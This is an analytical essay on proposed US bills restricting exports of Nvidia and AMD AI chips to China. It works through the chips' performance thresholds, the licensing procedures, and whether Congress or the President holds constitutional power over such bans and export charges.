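The manufacturers' published specifications are enough to calculate most of the results. Manufacturers already count each multiplication and addition as a separate operation, so TPP is the advertised trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length.

Nvidia's headline figure for the H200 is 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips half the numbers in a calculation because they are zero. BIS counts operations without the shortcut, which halves the figure to 1,979. The H200's TPP is therefore

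1,979 × 8 = 15,832

and since its die measures 814 square millimetres, its performance density is

15,832 ÷ 814 = 19.4

Both results are below the limits of 21,000 and 21, and the H200 went on the market before 2026, so it is a covered chip and not a restricted one. If sparsity were counted, its TPP would be 31,664, making it a restricted chip, and BIS would have to refuse exports of it.

The same arithmetic gives these results for other chips:

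| Chip | Trillion operations per second at 8 bits | TPP | Performance density | Tier under S. 4456 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Covered, because of its memory |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 19.4 | Covered |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | 20,920 | about 9 | Covered |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 4,500 | 36,000 | about 22.5 | Restricted |
| Half a B200, sold from 2027 | 2,250 | 18,000 | about 22.5 | Restricted |

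The MI325X, AMD's main competitor to the H200, falls below the upper limit of 21,000 by 80 points, or 0.4 per cent. The drafters probably chose that limit with the chip in mind. The Lobby News' *S. 4456 · 119th Congress · Senate* notes that BIS had moved both chips to case-by-case review. The bill leaves both eligible for licences. The MI325X also has a low density because AMD spreads its circuits over a dozen dies with a large combined area.

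The half-B200 in the last row is hypothetical but realistic. A B200 consists of two large dies joined together, and a manufacturer that wanted to stay under 21,000 could sell them separately. The density test would probably catch a single die. If each die measures 800 square millimetres, the density is 18,000 ÷ 800 = 22.5. However, Nvidia has not published the exact area, which could change the result. A die of 858 square millimetres, the most that current lithography machines can print in one exposure, would have a density of just under 21.

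The rule for new chips removes that uncertainty. It restricts any data-centre chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 if its TPP reaches 4,800, a limit the half-B200 would exceed almost fourfold. Slowing a chip to just below that limit would not be enough. With a TPP of 4,700, it would need more than 2,900 square millimetres of silicon, over three times the area of the H200, to keep its density under 1.6. In practice, a new chip's TPP would have to stay below 2,400, less than a sixth of the H200's. Nvidia responded to the rules of 2022 and 2023 by designing new chips to fit under them. Under this rule, new chips would face a much lower ceiling than old ones, so the H200 would remain the fastest Nvidia chip that BIS could license for China, however old it became.

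The bill leaves two loopholes. Its tests for restricted chips omit memory bandwidth, so Nvidia could design a successor to the H20 with the same modest computing power but much faster memory. That chip might be very good at running trained AI models, and BIS could license it under the lower tier. The bill also does not define "first marketed for sale", so a company might argue that a slightly altered, renamed H200 is still the product it launched before 2026.

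### What would happen to the H200

On the day it became law, S. 4456 would terminate every existing licence to export covered chips, such as the H200, to Chinese buyers, including the approvals for the 880,000 chips. BIS would then have to deny each new application within one business day of receiving it. That would leave no time for the usual referral to other departments, which would be unnecessary because denial would be mandatory.

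This blanket denial lasts until 14 days after the Secretary of Commerce sends Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". The strategy must include an estimate of how many AI chips China can make and a judgment on whether China would slow its own chip program if it could buy American ones. That judgment bears on the central argument for selling the H200, which is that sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology.

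The bill sets no deadline for the strategy. An administration that wanted to sell H200s could write one quickly and reopen licensing within weeks, while one that opposed the sales could prolong the temporary denial for as long as it liked by leaving the strategy unfinished. A bill meant to limit executive discretion would therefore give the Secretary a good deal of control over the H200.

Once the denial ends, BIS may license H200s one sale at a time, but not through a general licence covering many sales. At least 30 days before approving a sale, it must send the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees the application, the proposed licence and several certifications. The wait is 60 days for notices sent between 10 July and 7 September, when members are often away.

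The certifications require far more of officials than the arms sales notices do. BIS must certify that there are "verifiable and enforceable mechanisms" to ensure that the buyer "has not, does not, and will not" support China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, even indirectly. The government must also have no information suggesting that the buyer does so. It is hard to see how BIS could certify this for Tencent or Alibaba. According to Lau and colleagues, BIS had approved 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, and both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

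BIS must also certify that the sale will not harm the American lead in total installed computing power. If American data centres held the equivalent of 10 million H200s and Chinese ones 2 million, the lead would be five to one, and selling China another 500,000 would cut it to four to one. A strict reading of the clause therefore rules out almost any sale large enough to matter. Officials who favoured a sale would reply that 10,000 chips have no measurable effect on the lead, and the bill does not specify how small an effect they may ignore. The lower tier could thus block nearly all sales under one administration and require only paperwork under another.

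Congress's power to stop an H200 sale became weaker as the bill developed. Under the House bill of December 2025, BIS could not issue the licence if Congress enacted a joint resolution against it within 30 days, and the resolution would follow the fast-track procedure used for arms sales. Mast's June amendment kept the joint resolution but dropped the fast track. It also limited the licensing details a resolution could mention to the number and type of chips and the buyer's identity. S. 4456 as introduced has no joint-resolution clause and requires only notice and a waiting period.

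The June amendment and S. 4456 differ less than they appear to. Congress can always pass a law against a particular export, whether or not an earlier statute provides for it. Fast-track procedures gave opponents of arms sales their chance of a vote, but neither text includes them. Opponents of an H200 sale would need to get a resolution through committee, past a possible filibuster and over a likely veto before the licence was issued. They would have a better chance of embarrassing officials with the certifications than of overriding them.

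### Countries, buyers and parent companies

All the bills cover mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau, but their other targets vary. The SAFE Chips Act uses a list from defense procurement law that names China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The RESTRICT Act covers every country that was in Group D:5 on 1 January 2025, more than twenty. Mast's original bill covered the four countries on the SAFE list, Cuba, and Venezuela "under the regime of Nicolas Maduro Moros". The 2026 texts drop Venezuela and let the Secretary of State designate any other D:5 country by publishing a notice.

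Each bill also covers companies abroad based on who owns them. Under the SAFE Chips Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act, BIS would have to treat the Shanghai company's Singapore subsidiary the same as its parent. Neither ownership test applies to a Singaporean-owned company in Singapore that rents its chips to Chinese customers or secretly resells them. Separate provisions on remote access and smuggling address those cases.

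The bills differ in how they treat American companies operating in China. The SAFE Chips Act covers any shipment "to or in" the country, so an American carmaker could not send B200s to its own research office in Shanghai. The AI OVERWATCH Act applies to an "entity" located in China, which clearly includes a Chinese subsidiary but may not include a branch that is not a separate legal entity. The RESTRICT Act covers companies "primarily located" there, so BIS could probably license a shipment to the carmaker's Shanghai branch.

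The main terms compare as follows:

| | SAFE Chips Act | RESTRICT Act | AI OVERWATCH Act (S. 4456) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H200s for China | BIS must refuse | BIS must refuse | BIS must refuse until 14 days after the strategy, then may license with notice |
| B200s for China | BIS must refuse | BIS must refuse | BIS must refuse |
| Existing licences | Continue | Continue | End on enactment |
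| Presidential waiver | None | None | None |
| End date | None | Five years after enactment | None |
| When officials may change the definition | 30 months after enactment | 24 months after enactment | 24 months after the strategy |
| Who must agree to a change | A majority of the committee that decides on the Entity List | BIS alone, after consulting Congress | A majority of the Operating Committee for Export Policy, after consulting Congress |

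### The exemption for trusted companies

The AI OVERWATCH Act would also loosen some controls. American cloud companies that want to build data centres abroad need a licence for each shipment of chips to some countries. The bill would exempt a "trusted United States person" from those requirements if the chips stay under its ownership and control and do not go to Macau, Hong Kong or a D:5 country. Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports* describes the result as exporting AI capability as a service while American companies keep the hardware.

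The exemption covers Blackwells too, because every restricted chip is also a covered chip. An American company could therefore install B200s in a data centre in the United Arab Emirates without a licence, but BIS would have to deny any licence to export them to Shanghai.

To qualify, a company would have to meet security standards for its buildings, networks and remote users, check who its customers are, and submit to annual audits or attestations. Owners based in countries of concern could hold no more than 10 per cent of the company in total. The company could not place more than half of its computing power outside the United States. If it owned 200,000 H200s and no other chips, it could keep at most 100,000 of them abroad. BIS would have 90 days after enactment to consult the public and write the detailed rules.

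The RESTRICT Act has a similar exemption without the limit on computing power abroad. The SAFE Chips Act has no such exemption, which makes it the most purely restrictive of the three. The exemption gives the large cloud companies a reason to support a bill that Nvidia has reason to oppose.

### Eighteen months or permanent

Lau and colleagues described the AI OVERWATCH ban as permanent, while Eastland described it as a ban of "at least 18 months". The text of S. 4456 suggests how both descriptions could be correct.

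In S. 4456, the duty to deny licences for restricted chips has no end date, so it would last until Congress repealed it. But starting 24 months after the Secretary submits the strategy, BIS could change the technical thresholds that define a restricted chip. If it raised the upper limit from 21,000 to 40,000 and adjusted the density test and the rule for new chips, the B200 would drop into the lower tier. BIS could then license it for China after notifying Congress, while the duty to deny licences for faster chips would remain.

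To make that change, BIS would have to find that it had no adverse effect on national security, consult the two committees at least 30 days before it took effect, update the strategy, and win a majority vote of the Operating Committee for Export Policy. The bill would thus give the other departments a vote that they lack in ordinary licensing disputes, which the Operating Committee's chair decides alone. But all the officials voting would answer to the President, so a united administration could expect to win.

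The 18-month figure first appeared in July, in a news report that Banks's office reposted, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). According to the report, the Senate's version would "shorten the ban" from two years to 18 months. But S. 4456 contains no two-year ban. Its only two-year period is the 24 months during which BIS may not change the thresholds, so the report most likely described a cut in that freeze. Eastland's phrase "at least" also fits this reading, since the ban would continue after the freeze ended unless officials acted.

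Another possible reading is that the ban simply expires. Senator Jim Banks's office wrote in *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) that the measure affirms Trump's policy of prohibiting exports of the most advanced chips "and extends it for 18 months". Lau and colleagues may also have seen a November draft that removed the time limit, though Eastland's sources said the bills had changed only minimally.

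The practical difference is large. Suppose the President signs the defense bill on 20 December 2026 and the Secretary submits the strategy on 20 March 2027. The possible versions would give these dates:

| Version of the ban | Earliest date on which the B200 could become licensable for China without a new law |
| --- | --- |
| S. 4456 as introduced | 20 March 2029, if officials change the thresholds |
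| The same, with an 18-month freeze | 20 September 2028, if officials change the thresholds |
| A ban that expires 18 months after enactment | 20 June 2028, automatically |
| A permanent ban with fixed thresholds | Never |

The second row is the most probable on the evidence available by 5 December. It would be weaker than a permanent ban, because a determined administration could end the denial of B200 licences in the autumn of 2028. It would still be stronger than an expiring ban, because BIS would have to keep refusing licences if the departments disagreed or did nothing. The freeze would run from the strategy rather than from enactment, so each month that the Secretary delayed the strategy would add a month to the freeze. The outcome depends on whether the final text puts an expiry date on the duty to deny, and on which event starts the 18 months.

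## Whether the Constitution lets Congress ban exports

Congress can almost certainly forbid the export of Blackwells to China, whether for 18 months or for good. The argument runs as follows:

1. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce with foreign nations.
2. A power to regulate trade includes a power to prohibit it.
3. The President's power to license dual-use exports comes from statutes that Congress passed.
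4. Congress may therefore withdraw that power, for all exports or for a particular chip.

Article I, section 8 gives Congress the power to "regulate" commerce with foreign nations, which plainly includes the sale of processors to a company in Shanghai. Even the Anti-Federalists, who opposed ratifying the Constitution, did not object to this clause, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Essay No. 43*. Congress might still lack the power to ban exports if the power to regulate trade does not include ending it, or if the President has some authority over exports that Congress cannot take away.

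### Regulating trade by forbidding it

Congress tested its power to ban exports as early as December 1807. While Britain and France were seizing American merchant ships, it laid an embargo on all ships in American ports bound for foreign ones. Foreign vessels could leave with whatever they already had on board. American ships trading along the coast had to post a bond worth twice the ship and its cargo, to guarantee that they would land their goods in the United States. The embargo covered nearly every product and every country and had no end date, so it was far broader than the chip bills.

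In *United States v. The William* (1808), the defenders of a ship the government had seized under the embargo laws argued that a power to regulate commerce could not be a power to annihilate it. John Davis, a federal trial judge in Massachusetts, rejected the argument. He reasoned that everyone accepted that Congress could prohibit some trade, and that the Constitution gives only the national government the power to decide how much.

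Davis also drew on the Constitution's history. One clause had prevented Congress from banning the slave trade before 1808. The framers would not have needed this clause unless the commerce power allowed Congress to ban a trade. Before the Constitution, the states could prohibit exports, as Massachusetts did in 1786. Nobody claimed in 1808 that the states still had this power, so either it had passed to Congress or no government had it any longer.

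Davis also held that Congress may restrict trade for purposes other than helping trade, including defence. He thought the Constitution did not require an expiry date, since a nation restricting trade to protect itself should not have to announce when it will stop. On that reasoning, the choice between an 18-month ban on chip exports and a permanent one is purely a question of policy.

Davis was only a trial judge, and a jury later returned the ship to its owners despite his ruling, as *United States v. The William and The Phenomena of Jury Nullification* (2017) recounts. The Supreme Court heard many cases under the embargo laws, but by 1824 it had still not ruled on whether they were constitutional. That year, in *Gibbons v. Ogden*, Chief Justice John Marshall struck down a steamboat monopoly that New York had granted. He described the commerce power as complete in itself, with no limits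 except those in the Constitution. He also mentioned embargoes as a power that everyone acknowledged the government to have, but only to support his point that "commerce" includes navigation.

The Supreme Court later upheld outright bans, mostly on imports. In *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904), which concerned a ban on low-quality tea, it said that no individual has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. In *Weber v. Freed* (1915), it unanimously upheld a ban on importing films of prize fights, relying on Congress's complete control over foreign commerce, according to Chan Robles' *Constitution of the USA*. In *Brolan v. United States*, an opium case from the same year, the Court treated that control as limited only by other parts of the Constitution. The encyclopedia entry *Foreign Commerce* gives the ban on export taxes as an example.

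Import cases do not strictly settle the law on exports. But the commerce clause does not distinguish between imports and exports, and the embargo was mainly a ban on exports. Justia's *Interstate Versus Foreign Commerce* calls it "firmly established" that Congress may prohibit foreign commerce, within specific limits such as due process.

Scholars who want to narrow the commerce power mostly don't challenge Congress's power over foreign commerce. Randy Barnett, a prominent advocate of limited federal power, argues that Congress may prohibit commerce with foreign nations but not commerce among the states, according to a bibliography from Georgetown Law. Anthony Colangelo takes a more restrictive view. He reads the phrase "with foreign nations" as requiring a connection to the United States, which in some cases would make the foreign power narrower than the domestic one.

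Colangelo's argument would matter for the foreign direct product rule. If Nvidia designs a B200 in California and has it made in Taiwan for a buyer in Shanghai, the American connection is obvious. The connection is much weaker if a Dutch company designs the chip and the Taiwanese factory only uses an American machine to make it. A court could uphold the ban for the first chip and still have doubts about the second. The same doubts would apply to BIS's present rules, since Congress cannot give BIS more power than Congress itself has.

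### Where the licensing power comes from

Presidents have controlled dual-use exports under statutes for decades. Khawam notes that Congress has passed four comprehensive laws on the subject since 1949. When one of them lapsed in 2001, the President kept the licensing system running under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which lets the President regulate foreign transactions during a declared emergency. He did not claim a power of his own to do so, and his successors also relied on IEEPA until Congress passed ECRA in 2018.

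The practice began in the 1790s. Justice Clarence Thomas collected the early statutes in his dissent in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), a Supreme Court case about tariffs. In 1794 Congress let President Washington impose an embargo while Congress was out of session. In 1795 it let him permit exports of arms and military stores that another statute prohibited. If the President could have licensed those exports on his own authority, Congress would not have needed to pass the 1795 law.

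Thomas cited these statutes to show how freely Congress could delegate its trade powers to the President. He noted that the king had governed foreign trade in England and that the framers gave that power to Congress. He concluded that Congress could delegate it more freely than, for example, the power to define crimes. He would therefore have let President Trump keep his tariffs. But Congress can take back a power it has delegated, so even this generous view of presidential authority supports the chip bills.

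### The case for presidential power

Supporters of a strong presidency can start with *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936). In 1934, during a war between Bolivia and Paraguay, Congress let President Franklin Roosevelt ban arms sales to both countries if he found that a ban might help restore peace. He imposed one, and prosecutors charged an American manufacturer with conspiring to sell machine guns to Bolivia. The company argued that Congress had given the President too much discretion.

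The Supreme Court upheld the ban. Justice George Sutherland wrote that Congress may delegate broadly in foreign affairs, which was enough to decide the case, but he also described the President as the nation's "sole organ" in international relations. He wrote that the President has confidential information and diplomats in other countries, and that neither the Senate nor Congress can intrude on his negotiations.

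This language fits AI chips quite well. Suppose the President is negotiating with Beijing over rare earths, the metals that American factories need for magnets and weapons. China offers steady supplies in return for 10,000 Blackwell chips. The President knows from intelligence reports how close Chinese companies are to making an equivalent chip, and he must answer within days. A statutory ban would stop him from making that trade. On this view, export licences are so closely tied to diplomacy that a rigid ban interferes with the President's constitutional role.

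In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), a President defeated a statute in court. Congress had ordered the State Department to record "Israel" as the birthplace of an American born in Jerusalem if the citizen or a parent asked. The department refused because the United States then took no position on which country had sovereignty over the city. The Supreme Court held that only the President may recognise foreign governments and their territory, and that Congress cannot make him contradict himself in a passport. In dissent, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Court had never before accepted a President's direct defiance of an act of Congress in foreign affairs.

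Neither precedent goes far enough to let the President allow a chip sale that Congress has banned. In *Curtiss-Wright* the President was enforcing an export ban that Congress had authorised, so Sutherland's broader remarks were unnecessary to the result. Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar point in the Supreme Court's tariff case, stressing that the 1934 statute confined Roosevelt to one class of goods and two countries and required a finding. *Zivotofsky* is the opinion most favourable to the President, but the majority declined to adopt the "sole organ" theory as a general rule. It also observed that recognising a country may mean little without an ambassador, treaties and looser trade restrictions, all of which need action by the Senate or the whole Congress.

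*United States v. Guy W. Capps, Inc.* (1953) is a closer parallel to the Blackwell bargain. The executive branch had made an agreement with Canada about potato imports without following the procedure in a statute on farm imports. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to enforce the agreement because the Constitution gives Congress, not the President, the power to regulate foreign commerce. The Supreme Court affirmed the result on other grounds, so courts may follow the Fourth Circuit's reasoning but are not bound by it. Applied to chips, that reasoning would mean that a presidential promise to Beijing could not authorise BIS to license the 10,000 Blackwells.

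A formal treaty might override a statutory ban. Davis noted in 1808 that the treaty power qualifies Congress's power over commerce, and under modern doctrine a treaty that takes effect as domestic law overrides an earlier conflicting statute. The President would need two-thirds of the senators present to approve the treaty, or 67 if all of them voted. Repealing the ban would take fewer Senate votes, in practice 60, but the House would also have to pass the repeal.

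### A President who licenses a banned chip

The usual test for such conflicts comes from Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), which later courts have followed more than the majority opinion. President Truman had seized the country's steel mills without statutory authority to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ordered him to give them back. Jackson argued that a President's power depends on what Congress has done about the matter.

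A President's power is greatest when he acts with Congress's authorisation, because he then has both his own powers and those Congress has delegated. An H200 licence granted under ECRA today has that authorisation. If a court held it unconstitutional, that would generally mean that the federal government as a whole lacked the power to grant it.

If Congress has neither granted nor denied authority, the President must rely on his own powers. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight" in which both branches may have some authority and the result may depend on events. Chip exports would fall into this zone if Congress repealed ECRA and every other export statute without replacing them, but exporters would then not need a licence.

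A President's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress, because he can then rely only on his own constitutional powers, minus any that Congress has over the subject. If the AI OVERWATCH Act became law and the President ordered BIS to license the 10,000 Blackwells, he would have to show that the power to permit exports belongs to him alone, as the power to recognise governments does. The Constitution expressly gives Congress power over foreign commerce, so he would have very little power of his own to rely on.

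Two early cases support this result. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), Congress had authorised the navy to seize American ships sailing to French ports, and President Adams's administration told captains to stop ships coming from those ports as well. The Supreme Court held a captain who followed that instruction liable for damages. In *Gilchrist v. Collector* (1808), Justice William Johnson, a Jefferson appointee, rebuked President Jefferson for going beyond the embargo statutes, as vLex's *Embargo Acts (1807–1809)* describes. In both cases the executive had been stricter than Congress, but the same reasoning applies when it is more lenient, because the President cannot change which trade Congress has made illegal.

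The President would have a better argument in a true emergency. If he needed to send restricted chips to an American intelligence post inside China, for instance, he could invoke his powers as commander in chief. A judge might well read the statute as not covering the government's own equipment. That narrow exception would not extend to commercial sales.

### The objection to the AI OVERWATCH Act

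The public attack on the bill was mostly political. Loomer wrote that it "yanks control of advanced AI chip exports away from President Trump" and gives Congress a veto, as Newsmax reported. Sacks endorsed a similar post with the word "Correct". Neither cited a case. In legal terms, the objection is that the bill encroaches on the President's foreign affairs powers under Article II.

Khawam replies in Lawfare that Congress's record supports the opposite conclusion. He cites the statutes that give the President licensing authority, half a century of notice requirements for arms sales, and the ban on exporting munitions to state sponsors of terrorism. Congress also moved commercial satellites onto the list of controlled military items in its defense bill for 1999, after a dispute over technology transfers to China. Khawam concludes that the constitutional questions are less dramatic than they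 first appear.

Khawam's conclusion seems right, but his evidence varies in strength. He notes that courts have never struck down the joint-resolution procedure for arms sales, but this shows little because Congress has never used it to stop a sale permanently and Presidents have had no reason to challenge it. The ban on munitions has a waiver, which avoids a direct conflict between Congress and the President. The AI OVERWATCH Act has no waiver, so it is more likely to end up in court, but the omission also makes Congress's will unmistakable, which matters under Jackson's test.

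Trump and Congress may never clash over the ban. According to Eastland, Trump has repeatedly supported keeping both Nvidia's Blackwell chips and its newer Vera Rubin chips from China. He could also sign the defense bill and state that he will interpret the ban consistently with his constitutional powers, as Presidents often do when they dislike part of a large bill. Such a statement records an objection but does not change the law.

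### How the Court reads delegated trade powers

A President who wanted to allow exports of a banned chip would probably look for permission in another statute rather than claim a power to defy Congress. His lawyers might cite the Secretary's power under ECRA to create exceptions to the licence requirement, or the words in IEEPA that let the President "regulate" exports through licences.

*Learning Resources* makes the second route less promising. In 2025 President Trump used IEEPA to impose tariffs on nearly all imports, on the theory that a power to "regulate" importation includes a power to tax it. The Supreme Court rejected that theory in February 2026 by six votes to three. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that Congress has always used explicit terms such as "duty" when it delegates tariff powers, and that no earlier President had read IEEPA to authorize tariffs.

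Three of the six Justices in the majority, Roberts, Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, applied the major questions doctrine, under which officials who claim an extraordinary power must show that Congress clearly granted it. The other three, Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought that ordinary reading of the statute was enough. On either approach, it would be hard to read the single word "regulate" as permitting a forbidden chip sale, especially when a newer and more specific statute requires BIS to refuse it.

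The decision leaves the President some room. The government had conceded that the power to impose tariffs in peacetime belongs to Congress alone, and Roberts limited his reasoning accordingly. Gorsuch accepted that the major questions doctrine may have less force where the President has constitutional powers that overlap with those of Congress. The three dissenters would not apply it to foreign affairs. If the government could persuade a court that chip licences are a tool of diplomacy, it might get a more generous reading of a vague statute than it got for tariffs. A clear command to deny every licence would leave little vagueness to exploit, so the drafters have good reason to say that the ban applies despite IEEPA and despite BIS's power to make exceptions.

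The ruling does not threaten the ban itself, because the majority distinguished taxing trade from blocking it and cited blocking imports and prohibiting transactions as normal uses of IEEPA. The bills let officials add "functionally equivalent" chips or further arms-embargoed countries, but they do not delegate too much power. Like the 1934 statute on Bolivia and Paraguay, they confine officials to a narrow class of goods and a short list of destinations.

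### Chip laws that would be harder to defend

A chip export ban could still be unconstitutional if it punished a particular company. Suppose that Congress, angry over the November scandal, banned Nvidia by name from exporting to China but let AMD sell chips of the same speed there. Nvidia would call this a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a particular person or group without a trial. The Constitution forbids such laws, but a law that names its target isn't necessarily one. In *Nixon v. Administrator of General Services* (1977), the Supreme Court upheld a statute that gave the government custody of former President Nixon's papers. Judges ask whether the burden resembles a traditional punishment, whether it serves a legitimate purpose other than punishment, and whether legislators meant to punish.

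The federal appeals court in Washington has twice rejected claims that a law naming a technology company was a bill of attainder, meaning a law that punishes a named party without trial. The first case, in 2018, concerned a ban on federal agencies using software from Kaspersky, a Russian company, and the second, in 2024, concerned the law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app. In both cases Congress had acted on the risk that a foreign government would exploit the company. To defend a ban on Nvidia alone, the government would need evidence that Nvidia's chips were more likely than AMD's to reach the Chinese military, and Nvidia's lawyers would cite any senator's statement that the company deserved to suffer as evidence of intent to punish. A ban on sales to a named Chinese buyer would be much easier to defend, and so would the actual bills, which define chips by their performance.

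Cancelling licences raises a different problem. S. 4456 would end BIS's existing approvals for nearly 880,000 chips, and Nvidia could argue that the government had taken its property without compensation or due process, in violation of the Fifth Amendment. But an export licence is permission that BIS can revoke, and the holder knows this when it receives one. In *Mitchell Arms v. United States* (1993), a federal appeals court held that an importer had lost no property right when officials withdrew the permits under which it had bought rifles, because it had never had a right to import the guns. The same court ruled against importers of Chinese weapons in *B-West Imports v. United States* (1996), after President Clinton's embargo made their permits worthless.

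Nvidia would still own the chips and could sell them elsewhere. It would not be entitled to a separate hearing on each licence, because Congress would be changing the rule for everyone. Its claim would be stronger if Congress seized the chips, or if the government kept a charge the company had paid to ship them, but S. 4456 does neither.

A ban on publishing chip designs would be far more likely to be struck down. Export law already covers technology as well as goods, and BIS can require a licence before an engineer e-mails a confidential design file to a factory in Shanghai. But its regulations generally exempt published information. If Congress forbade a professor to post a processor design on a public website, it would be restricting speech because of its content, and probably before publication. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption software, a federal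 appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. To defend the ban, the government would have to show a grave and specific danger that no narrower rule could prevent. It might be able to show this for instructions to build a weapon, but is unlikely to for a whole field of engineering. The chip bills avoid this problem because they control hardware.

Congress's power would be weakest if it forbade the President to negotiate about chips. It tried something similar in 2011, when it barred the White House science office from spending money on bilateral work with China. The office met Chinese officials anyway. Justice Department lawyers advised that Congress could not use its spending power to stop the President's chosen representatives from conducting diplomacy. The Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, concluded that the office had broken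 the law by paying for the meetings. No court settled the dispute, but *Curtiss-Wright* and *Zivotofsky* both support the President's control over talks. He could therefore discuss Blackwell chips with Beijing even if Congress forbade it, but under an export ban he could offer only to ask Congress to change the law.

### Why Congress may ban exports but not tax them

The Constitution has one rule specific to exports, the Export Clause: "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." Some delegates to the Constitutional Convention of 1787, including Alexander Hamilton, wanted the new government to be able to tax exports, as Fortune (2025) recounts. They lost to southern delegates, who feared that a northern majority would fund the whole government by taxing the South's tobacco and rice.

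The Export Clause mentions taxes and duties, not prohibitions, so Congress may stop a sale altogether but may not charge a fee to allow it. A fee gives the government a reason to exploit a trade for revenue, which the southern delegates feared, while a ban raises no money. The Supreme Court rejected the idea that a power to forbid includes a power to charge when it held that tariffs differ "in kind, not degree" from a prohibition. It used the Export Clause as evidence, reasoning that IEEPA covers exports as well as imports, so part of the statute would be unconstitutional if "regulate" included taxing.

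The distinction makes the current H200 policy more vulnerable than a refusal to allow the sales would be. The government collects the 25 per cent payment on H200 sales as an import tariff. BIS requires the chips to stop in the United States for testing on their way from Taiwan to China, and the tariff is due when they enter.

The Congressional Research Service sets out how a court might treat the 25 per cent tariff. Past decisions forbid taxes on exported goods and on activities closely tied to exporting them, such as insuring the cargo or issuing its shipping documents, but allow general taxes that happen to affect exporters, such as a tax on a company's net income. The government can argue that the tariff is an ordinary import duty, since it does not apply to chips made in the United States and might apply to some imported for American use. But the proclamation imposing it exempts nearly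 every domestic use, including data centres, research and consumer products, and the chips would probably not enter the country if BIS did not require the tests. A court could easily conclude that the duty applies to them because they are on their way to China.

The government may charge exporters a user fee, meaning payment for a service, if the amount roughly matches what they use. Suppose that an H200 costs $30,000 and that testing a shipment of 10,000 costs $1 million. A charge of $1 million could pass as a user fee. The 25 per cent tariff would come to

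0.25 × $30,000 × 10,000 = $75 million

and it would double if the price doubled, although the tests would cost the same. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exports of only 0.125 per cent of the cargo's value, because value was a poor measure of how much an exporter used the harbour. The chip tariff is 200 times that rate.

The constitutional objection would be weaker if the chips went straight from Taiwan to Shanghai, because nobody would have exported them "from any State", as the Cato Institute points out. Bringing them through the United States let the government collect an import tariff, but it also made the shipments fit the wording of the Export Clause more closely.

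The charge also has statutory problems. The tariff rests on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the President "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. Because Section 232 mentions duties, it gives the tariff a firmer basis than IEEPA could. But the Congressional Research Service questions whether a charge meant to raise money from exports adjusts imports. ECRA also forbids any fee "in connection with" a licence application, and the service found no court decision on how broadly that phrase applies.

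Congress could fix both statutory defects by amending the two laws, but fixing a violation of the Export Clause would take a constitutional amendment. BIS, however, can already refuse an H200 licence under ECRA, and Congress can require it to refuse. If a chipmaker persuaded a court to strike down the 25 per cent charge, the government might therefore stop granting the licences.

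## Statutory bans on exports to named countries

Congress has banned exports to particular countries many times, but it has nearly always left the President a way to allow sales. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran* (2020, updated August 2026) describes this pattern in the laws on Iran. Both Congress and the President have wanted to be able to adjust sanctions as events change, so the statutes mostly give the President waivers, licensing powers or both. A ban on Blackwell sales to China with no waiver would depart from that practice, though some older laws are nearly as strict.

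### Weapons for state sponsors of terrorism

Khawam cites section 40 of the AECA as a precedent for the chip ban. The section, codified as *Transactions with countries supporting acts of international terrorism*, bars officials from selling, financing or licensing any munitions item for a listed country. American companies may not export one there, or sell it to a third party if they have reason to know that it will end up there. They are also liable if a foreign subsidiary they control does either. A wilful violation carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million.

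Because Blackwells are dual-use items and not munitions, section 40 would not stop a shipment of them even to Iran, although other laws would.

Section 40 applies once the Secretary of State determines that a government has repeatedly supported acts of international terrorism. It does not name any countries. After a determination, officials must suspend any deliveries and licences already under way, unless the Secretary finds "unusual and compelling circumstances" after consulting Congress. The three countries still on the terrorism sponsor list in August 2026 were Iran, Cuba and North Korea (Watkins, 2026, *US removes Syria from terrorism sponsor designation after 47 years*).

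The President can waive the ban for a specific transaction that he determines is essential to national security interests. At least 15 days beforehand, he must consult the foreign affairs committees and report who will receive the items, what they will use them for, and the price at each step of the deal. Congress wrote these terms in 1989. The original waiver, from August 1986, required only that an export be "important to the national interests". Congress probably wanted to know the prices because of the Iran-Contra affair, which became public a few months after the original waiver passed. Reagan's aides had secretly sold missiles to Iran and sent profits to rebels in Nicaragua.

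President Obama used the waiver in September 2013 to send protective gear against chemical weapons to vetted opposition groups in Syria. Section 40 also exempts covert operations that the President reports to Congress under the intelligence laws, and it leaves in place a separate override in the Foreign Assistance Act.

### Taking a country off the list

Removing a country from the list ends the ban altogether, which gives the President a much broader power than the waiver. If the country has new leaders, he can remove it without a waiting period by certifying that its leadership and policies have fundamentally changed, that it does not support terrorism, and that it has promised not to. If the same government is still in power, he must certify that it has given no support to terrorism for six months and has promised to give none in future, then wait 45 days. Congress can stop this slower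 process by enacting a joint resolution, but the President can veto it, and Congress has never enacted one.

Syria was the latest country to leave the list. Trump notified Congress in July 2026 (JNS, *US removes Syria from state terror sponsors list*), and Secretary of State Rubio removed the designation on 24 August, when the 45 days had ended (Hürriyet Daily News, *US removes Syria from state sponsors of terrorism list*). President Assad had fallen in December 2024, so the administration could perhaps have used the quicker route.

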